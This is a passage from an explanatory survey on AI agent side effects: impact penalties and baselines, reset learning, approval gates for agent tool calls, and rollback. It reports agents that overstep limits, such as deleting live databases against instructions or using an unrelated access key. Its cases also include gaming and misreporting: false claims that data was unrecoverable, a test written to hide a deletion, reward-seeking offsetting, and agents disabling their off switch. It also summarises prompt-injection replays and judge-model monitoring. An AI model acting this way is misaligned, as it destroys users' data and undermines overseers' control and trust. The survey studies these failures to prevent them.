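where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state with which the agent's effects are compared, and $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it. The number $\beta$ sets the price of a change. It should be high enough to make the agent walk around a vase, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

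The simplest version penalises the agent for losing the way back to its starting state. Let $N$ be the number of steps it takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1. The *reachability* of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

the average value of $\gamma^N$ under the best policy $\pi$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is $1-R(s_t;s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A *reversibility reward* does the same thing by paying the agent for keeping the way back open.

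This works until the task requires something irreversible. Once the agent has broken an egg, it can't return to the start and receives the full penalty of 1. Setting the kitchen on fire after that adds no further penalty.

*Relative reachability* corrects this by counting everything that the agent can no longer reach. For a set $S$ of possible states, it is the average loss

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

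Suppose a kitchen has a door and a window, which open and close freely, and an egg, which can break only once. That makes eight states. A fire leads to a ninth, in which everything is burnt for good. With $\gamma=1$, so that only the possibility of getting somewhere matters and not the time, the penalties compared with the start are:

| What the agent has done | States it can still reach | Reversibility penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
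|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the window | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken the egg | 5 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Burnt the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 8/9 |

Under this formula, an agent that has already broken the egg still has a reason not to burn the kitchen. But the formula gives every state the same weight, so the penalty for breaking an egg that a child has painted is no higher than for any other egg. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from people.

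### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want to do something else in the same place. A broken vase can't hold flowers for a dinner party, for example, but breaking the vase wouldn't matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

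Their agent imagines an unknown second task that starts where the current one leaves off. It receives an extra reward for being able to do that task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T,s'_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\;E\Big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\Big].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to complete it from state $s$. The current state is $s_T$, and the baseline $s'_T$ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. In the simplest version, every state is equally likely to be the goal of the next task.

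For example, let $\gamma=0.9$ and suppose that arranging the flowers would have taken three steps if the agent had done nothing. If it still takes three, this task contributes $0.9^3\approx 0.73$ to the expected value, before weighting. If the agent has put the vase on a high shelf and the task now takes five steps, it contributes 0.59. If the agent has broken the vase, it contributes nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid causing inconvenience as well as damage. The reversibility reward is the special case in which the only possible future task is returning to the start.

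The "max" in the formula keeps the agent from meddling. Without it, the agent would earn more reward by keeping future tasks possible even when somebody else was about to make them impossible. If a person is about to eat a piece of sushi, eating it would make all future tasks that involve it impossible, so the agent would have a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. With the "max", the agent gets no credit for doing better on a future task than it could have done from the baseline. In the baseline the person eats the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by taking it away.

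They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when actions have predictable results, but the problem is harder when chance is involved. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a person will enter a room and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person from knocking it over, but it also shouldn't break the vase itself if nobody comes. It has to compare its effects with what would have happened without it in that particular case, and averaging the two cases gives the wrong baseline. In a simulation, a programmer can rerun the same random events without the agent's actions, but nobody can do that in a real room.

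Planners can also take future tasks into account. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task puts the block on a blue area, then has to move it again because the next task needs that area. A planner that estimates how much work likely future tasks will take puts the block somewhere else, which takes slightly more work at first. Prevention takes less work than cleanup here because the robot has to put the block somewhere anyway.

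### The open door

So far the agent has measured its effects against either the starting state or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing since the start. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues preferred a third, *stepwise* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

The stepwise baseline needs an addition to handle delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at the last step wouldn't have saved it, so the baseline gives no penalty. The agent therefore has to simulate the future after each action and be penalised for the breakage when it drops the vase.

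Even with this addition, the stepwise baseline can fail. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to leave a house and go to a shop. It has to open the door to get out, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it. Suppose it earns 10 for reaching the shop, each action costs 1, and the penalty for a broken vase is 5:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Compared with the previous step | Compared with the start |
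|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door and go | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Open the door, close it and go | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the wind will break the vase. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't remove the penalty of 5, so the agent saves a step by leaving without closing it. Some versions of the penalty count differences in either direction, so they penalise the agent again if it closes the door, because this saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

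Raising the penalty doesn't help. If the penalty is above 8, the agent stays at home, although it could have reached the shop without breaking anything.

If the agent compares its effects with the starting state, it is penalised for the vase only if the vase breaks. Closing the door loses it 1 point but avoids a 5-point penalty, so it closes the door. The vase has not broken yet, so this both restores the door to its earlier state and prevents harm to the vase.

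### Saving a vase and then breaking it

Closing the door is an example of *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own effects to get closer to the baseline. Offsetting can also undo what the task achieved. In a test from 2018, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing since the start, so saving it moves the world away from the baseline. Some agents therefore collected the reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

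Relative reachability penalises saving a vase, even though an intact vase leaves more options open. The formula counts the state with a broken vase as an option too, and the agent needs a few steps to reach it from a state where the vase is safe. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, that delay counts as a loss. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes the problem in this test for the version that penalises only losses.

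The stepwise baseline also avoids the problem, because a saved vase becomes part of the new default. This was why Krakovna and colleagues preferred it in 2018. By 2020 they had changed their minds because of the door. The same feature that keeps the agent from breaking the vase on the belt also keeps it from protecting the vase at home:

| Baseline | A person is about to eat the sushi | The agent has saved the vase from the belt | The agent has opened the door |
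|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing since the start | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing at the last step | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

None of the three is right in every case. (The table assumes relative reachability with a discount factor below 1. A plain reversibility reward leaves the sushi alone, but only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does.)

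*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes keeping the second baseline and changing the task reward to deal with the belt. The agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt, so it lost nothing when the vase broke afterwards. If it earned something for every moment the vase was intact, it would have a reason to keep the vase intact.

Rewarding the act also gave the agent a reason to repeat it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that in the first version of this test, the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again for more reward. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back, a fix she called a bit of a hack.

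### What to clean up and what to keep

The earlier test for cleaning up last required the facts in $V$ to be as they were before the task and the facts in $G$ to remain true. Here, the task reward takes the place of $G$, and the baseline determines what the agent should restore. If the reward leaves out part of what the task was for, a baseline of doing nothing since the start gives the agent a reason to undo that part.

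This demands a lot of whoever writes the reward, because much of a task's value lies in its consequences. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on an AI alignment website, imagines an AI system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. The penalty could exempt all the consequences of success, but then an agent told to paint cars pink could use tiny machines that keep copying themselves after they have painted the cars.

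The difference between people enjoying their pink cars and machines consuming the neighbourhood is mainly that we want the first and not the second. A general penalty was supposed to spare designers from listing what people want, but in cases like this they have to list it anyway. Krakovna has come to much the same view, and doubts that any useful measure of side effects can be neutral about human values.

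How long ago the change happened also matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, finds that short-term offsetting is often desirable, as with the door. Reversing an old change can do serious harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose an agent built a bridge ten years ago and now compares the world with one in which it never acted. It has a reason to take the bridge down, even though a town has since grown up on the far side. This is the problem of dependent actions again, and it gets worse every year if the baseline is that the agent has done nothing since the start.

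Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, but called this ad hoc. The reset would protect the bridge and still make the agent close the door on the way to the shop. It wouldn't help with anything the agent failed to undo during the task, since a door still open at the end would become part of the next baseline.

Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. A stepwise baseline would then not penalise spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Handing control to a person might be a better default for a car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

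A penalty on impact can also fail when two agents would each take over the whole job if the other stopped. Each can work out that its own inaction would have changed almost nothing, so both count their impact as close to zero, however much they do together.

### The experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future task reward in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent could take the sushi from the belt on its way to a goal. In another, a vase stood on the shortest path. In a third, a box blocked the way, and the agent could push it into a corner, where it would get stuck, or take a slightly longer route that left it movable. The last two had two or three coins to collect and the same number of boxes in the way. Each coin disappeared when collected, so the task itself could not be undone.

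The numbers below are the average interferences (for the sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per attempt at the end of training. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest world, so the researchers also tried estimating the reward with a neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
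| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, estimated | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward saved the vase but made no difference to the boxes, because the agent lost that reward whatever it did. The future task reward prevented every side effect when the computer could calculate it exactly, and about two-thirds or more of them when it couldn't. Every agent used the largest $\beta$ that still let it do its task, a value that a designer could find only by trial and error. None of the five worlds contained anything like the open door, so the argument about the door is supported only by reasoning.

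In the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested a related penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal, compared with doing nothing at that step. The method needed only one such goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In one type of level, the agent did 39% as much damage as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. In another, it avoided only a quarter of the damage. When the penalty was too high, the agent stopped moving.

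These penalties measure what the agent can still do, which isn't always what matters to others. An agent that locks a cupboard and keeps the key, for example, loses almost nothing, but everyone else loses access to what is inside. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection and proposes that a limit on harm to the people affected take priority over the agent's own objective. In the 2018 tests, some agents that were penalised only for losing options disabled their own off switch.

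The choice of baseline remains unsettled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it never penalises the same action twice and never penalises inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead penalises harm relative to a reference action, so a change that hurts nobody incurs no penalty.

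Much of the recent work on language-model agents measures side effects instead of building a penalty into training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The benchmark counts any change the user did not authorise as damage. This avoids the question of what would have happened by default, but the designers have to specify for each task which items and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone.

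*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) addresses the problem by training agents on examples of single mistaken actions. None of the agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when that was unclear.

Even an agent with a strong incentive to clean up may misidentify what to remove. *RepoClean* (2026) asked seven models to clean up 200 programs containing obsolete code. Among the 113 programs with at least one test file that passed beforehand, every model caused some passing files to fail. This happened in 115 runs, and in 72 of those the agent also repaired something that had been failing. One agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a passing test to check that the interface was gone.

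### Learning to reset

Another approach is to train an agent to clean up and use what it learns to decide when to stop. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. Their agent learns a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns to the starting position. The two policies take turns and learn from the same experience.

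The reset policy also acts as a brake. Before the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the value of that action for the reset policy. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failure earns 0, this is the probability that the reset will work. The agent acts only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min},$$

and otherwise the reset policy takes over at once. As the agent gets better at resetting, it can safely go further from the start. If several resets in a row fail, it asks a person for help.

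Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in simulation. In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned more slowly than one with ordinary training, but eventually did as well with half the manual resets. A simulated robot running on a cliff needed less than a tenth as many resets and ended up running better, because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

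The method has limits, some of which its designers point out. The agent still has to fall off the cliff a few times, because it can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether a block has slid out of reach or a wine glass has broken. And because the baseline is the starting state, cleaning up means undoing the task. This is useful when a robot needs the puck back for its next attempt, but not when its task was to lay the table.

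Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested how such methods perform as mistakes become harder to reverse. In one simulation, an agent has to get past a trap that pulls it in. When the trap was largest and too strong to escape, nearly all runs with Leave no Trace ended inside it. None did when the trap was the same size but had a weaker pull. The difficulty therefore came from irreversibility, not the shape of the course.

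They then added a shield that overrides the agent when its chance of getting back looks too low, and compared it with an ideal shield that knows exactly which states are hopeless. The table shows how many runs ended in the trap:

| Size of the trap (0 to 1) | No shield | Learned shield | Ideal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 88% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 93% | 91% | 0% |

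For the two largest traps, even the agent with the ideal shield never reached its goal. It stayed safe but didn't do the task.

An agent can predict harm and still be unable to prevent it. In another test, a robot arm had to push a cube that started near the edge of a table and was already sliding outwards. The learned shield predicted falls very accurately, but the arm couldn't reach around the cube to stop it. In the hardest version, about 95% of runs ended with the cube on the floor, even with the ideal shield. When Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the cube left the table just as often, but the arm could always get it back.

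## Deciding which agent actions need approval first

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for software companies. He was using Replit, a service where people describe the app they want and an agent builds it. He had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to leave things alone. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 of companies.

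When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that it was impossible because every version of the database was gone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post saying "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which would fit with him starting the rollback himself. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he would have given up recoverable data.

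A deletion in April 2026 did more harm before it was reversed. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an agent working on a test version had trouble with a login and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. People arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The agent had described the deletion as "irreversible", but Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

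Both agents were too pessimistic about recovery after the deletion. Before it, the PocketOS agent had made the opposite mistake and, by its own later explanation, assumed that the deletion would affect only the test version. Two cases don't show how often agents misjudge this, but they are a reason not to let an agent decide on the spot whether its own action is reversible. Recovery isn't guaranteed either. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work.

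### Between a proposed call and its effect

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program, often called a *harness*, that gives it a list of tools. The model uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and its inputs, such as "delete file" and "report.txt". The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

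A gate can hold the call at several points before it takes effect:

- The harness can hold it before sending it. It can ask the user, apply fixed rules or have a second model judge the call.
- The service that receives the call can ask for confirmation, or refuse if the agent's access key doesn't cover that action.
- The service can accept the call but wait before carrying it out, so that somebody can still cancel.

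Lemkin's warnings in capital letters were part of the text that the model read, so they worked only if the model followed them. Replit later gave each app a separate development database and by default kept the agent out of the live one, a limit that holds whatever the model does.

A safeguard on one way of performing an action is of little use if the agent can perform it another way. Deleting a volume on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but a call sent directly to Railway's servers deleted it at once. The PocketOS agent sent such a call, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct calls.

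Gates close to the effect cover more of the routes to it, but they have less information about what the user wanted. Railway's servers had no way to check whether Crane had asked for the deletion. The harness has the whole conversation, so a gate there can compare the call with the request. However, refusing one call doesn't stop the agent from reaching the same result with another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that such a workaround can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action's purpose and not just the particular call.

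### Five classes of action

A gate also needs a rule for which calls to hold. Waghmare and Sufi, who ran the experiments on undoing changes to files, Git and SQLite, propose sorting calls into five classes before they run:

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Someone has saved the earlier state, the agent or its user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
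| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this includes changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation |

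R1 corresponds to restoration and R2 to compensation. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and an unclassified call counts as R4. An operator can move some calls down to R1 by saving a copy first, provided the system confirms the copy before the call runs, but a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

An action qualifies for R1 only if the saved state survives it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) describes a case from February 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the live database of a course website, with two and a half years of students' work. The owner had nightly backups, but the same command deleted those too. Staff at Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that the owner couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The deletion belonged in R3, though anyone who knew about the nightly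 backups would probably have put it in R1.

The classes rank actions by how hard they are to undo, not by how bad a mistake would be. A thank-you note to a customer is R4 because the customer can't unread it. Ordering a thousand of the wrong laptops is R2 if the shop takes them back for a small fee. Most companies would rather have a person check the laptop order than the note. In the earlier cost comparison, a class gives some idea of the cost of cleanup and the residue, but not of the chance of error or the harm per hour. Waghmare and Sufi intend their classes to work alongside limits on severity and authority, and a spending limit would catch the laptop order.

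### Disagreements about the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything can do so irreversibly. The classifications are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about what each tool can do at its broadest.

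Many tools also have labels from their makers that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and could compare the result with their own classification for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, with the makers' labels giving the higher class for 85 and the lower class for 33. Some differences were inevitable because no combination of the makers' labels translates into R2.

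If every tool rated R2 or higher needed approval, 61 tools would need it under one set of labels but not the other. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry's labels and 41 only under the makers' labels. The comparison can't show whose label is correct for any of these tools.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 lower. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy either, because Sufi co-authored the study and produced most of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion wrongly classed a browser's search tool as having no effect, although the tool can write a file.

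The registry and Sufi's review disagreed most about which tools are restorable. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. The main open questions were whether an outsider might see the change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. Disagreement matters most for this class because an agent may take restorable actions first and report them later, so an action wrongly labeled restorable goes ahead without prior approval.

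Some tools can't be labeled simply as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to a half-written text when an agent closes a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page saved every change in the browser's storage, a plain text box kept its text in all three. Whether closing a tab is reversible therefore depends on the page and the browser, and you can't tell either from the tool's name.

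### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also asked which actions their gate would have held in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Nobody was attacking the agent in 1,209 of these runs, but in the other 949 the test's designers had planted malicious instructions in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link that success to a particular action in 29 of them.

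| Rule | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treat web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The *session guard* tracks what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the call goes only to approved destinations.

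Fetching a web page looks like reading, but it sends an address to somebody else's server, and that address can contain a password the agent has just read. A simple rule that requires approval only for writes would let the request through. The guard held 11 more actions than this rule, all because it treats web visits as a way to send data out. Without this, it does no better than the simple rule. Adding suspicious web visits to the simple rule would probably give the same benefit without the five classes.

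The guard made only nine more requests than the simple rule, but the difference may be larger in other settings. Even a version that held every web visit for approval would have made only 1,911 requests, so the harmless runs can't have contained many web visits. An agent that does research online would have to ask for approval much more often, unless its owner approved a long list of websites.

The 29 harmful actions are also a small and selective group. Even if they had been a random sample, holding all 29 for approval could still mean missing nearly one in ten harmful actions in general. A replay also can't show whether a user would have refused the harmful action, or what the agent would have tried next.

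The gate wouldn't have spared people much work. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one request across all the harmless runs.

### Looking for an undo before acting

Instead of giving each tool a class, a gate can look for a way back before each call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that works from a hand-written table of how to undo each tool's effects. Before the agent changes anything, the program takes the proposed calls in reverse order and looks up an undo for each. Every undo $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1:

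- An exact undo scores $w$, which is how confident the table's author is that the entry is right.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ stands for what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- If the call uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

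The score of a whole undo sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step,

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u),$$

and the gate refuses the call if there is no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. Suppose the author is 95% confident that a cancellation compensates for a booking. With a loss of 0.1 the score is $0.95\times 0.9=0.855$, and the booking goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2 it is 0.76, and the gate refuses.

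Taking the minimum score across a plan's steps lets one irreversible step stop it. But it doesn't add up small losses, so a plan to make twenty bookings, each with a tolerable cancellation fee, gets the same score as a plan to make one.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They used six models, most of them small and all well behind the best current ones. With the gate, the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones did worse. At the retailer, five of the six did worse, including gpt-oss-120B, whose score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

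At the retailer, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers ask for. Irreversibility is a reason to check that the user wants an action, but the gate blocked these calls without checking. Kang and colleagues also wrote a version that asks for confirmation and one that only keeps a log, but they have no reliable results for either.

The search for an undo may not be why the airline's agents improved. In one test, Kang and colleagues limited the gate to exact undos. The airline's table has none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Scores still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Weak agents may do better when something stops them from changing bookings. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

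Finding an undo doesn't guarantee that it will work, because the program doesn't simulate the state after the action or try out the undo. If the table lists an undo for a tool but leaves out one of the tool's irreversible effects, the gate can approve a call that it should have stopped.

### Whether people read what they approve

An approval request prevents harm only if the person answering it notices the mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. A careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

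Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells an automatic alternative. But low stakes don't explain the decline during a session as easily, because the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

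An approval request is worth much less if the person reading it is unlikely to catch a mistake. For a reader who catches 13.6% of errors, the potential loss must be more than seven times as large to justify the same interruption as for a reader who catches every error.

Users can even catch more mistakes when fewer actions need their approval. Suppose an agent makes four dangerous mistakes, and the user has to review 100 actions, including all four. If the mistakes are evenly spread, and the user catches 17% of those in the first 50 requests and 5% of those in the rest, they catch 0.44 mistakes on average. If they had to review only ten actions, including three of the mistakes, they would catch 0.51 on average with a tenth of the work. In both cases, more than three of the four mistakes still get through on average.

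Many people respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever is in that script.

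The owner of the course website had the same problem. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything on a stored list of computers and databases, and said it would be a cleaner way to remove some duplicates. That seemed logical, so the owner didn't stop it. But the agent had replaced the list with an older one that included the live website, and even a careful reader couldn't have seen that from the command itself.

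Better approval requests might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests including whether the user could recover from the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a request that links each action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. With either change, the owner might have read "deletes the course database and all its backups", which is much easier to refuse.

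### What developers advise

Anthropic has moved away from asking about every action. In August 2026 it made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels:

1. The agent may use tools that can't change anything, and others that the user has allowed, without a check.
2. It may edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes afterwards.
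3. A second model judges everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The second level relies on cleanup, and the third on prevention. The judging model has more than twenty rules, which cover irreversible deletions, sending private data out, weakening security and changing shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting the copies colleagues use. The judging model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

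If a call is blocked, the agent has to find a safer way or ask. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm therefore causes fairly little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but treated something the user had said as permission.

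Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, and warns against simply replacing careful human review with auto mode. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if reviews are rare enough for people to stay careful and reviewers can see what they are approving. The owner of the course website now works this way. The agent no longer runs any Terraform commands, and the owner reads each plan and carries out every deletion by hand.

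## Rolling back what an agent has done

Every gate lets some mistakes through, and people sometimes change their minds about actions they approved. Somebody then has to return the agent to an earlier point and let it continue. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, point out that this can involve two different things, the agent's memory and the state of the world.

### Memory and the world

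An agent's memory during a task is the text its model works from, which contains the request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A program can always roll this memory back by cutting the text off at an earlier point. The world state includes everything the agent has changed outside that text, such as files, bookings and sent messages, and a program can restore it only where those changes can be undone.

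Suppose an agent that is organising a party pays a $400 deposit for a hall and then gets stuck on the catering. Its user wants to take it back to the point before the payment. What happens next depends on what actually goes back:

| | The deposit stays paid | The hall refunds the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory still includes the payment | The agent carries on correctly | The agent treats the hall as booked when it isn't |
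| The agent's memory no longer includes the payment | The agent pays a second deposit | The agent starts again correctly |

An agent can mistakenly repeat a payment, a message or an order. These mistakes are easy to miss because a second payment looks like any other. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists repeating an external action among the failures that can happen while an automated service still appears healthy.

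A model can lose track of finished actions even without a rollback. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) asked several models to plan how to pick up wedding guests, then told them that an accident at 1 p.m. had tripled travel times around the airport. One driver, Pat, had reached the airport at 12:40, but DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting off for the airport at 1:05.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured what happens when memory and world get out of step. Their system takes an agent back to an earlier point, restores both its memory and its files, and adds a note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and then switched off one part at a time:

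| What goes back | Note from the failed attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 62.2% |
| Memory and files | Yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | Yes | 65.9% |
| Memory only | Yes | 43.9% |
| Memory and files | No | 51.2% |

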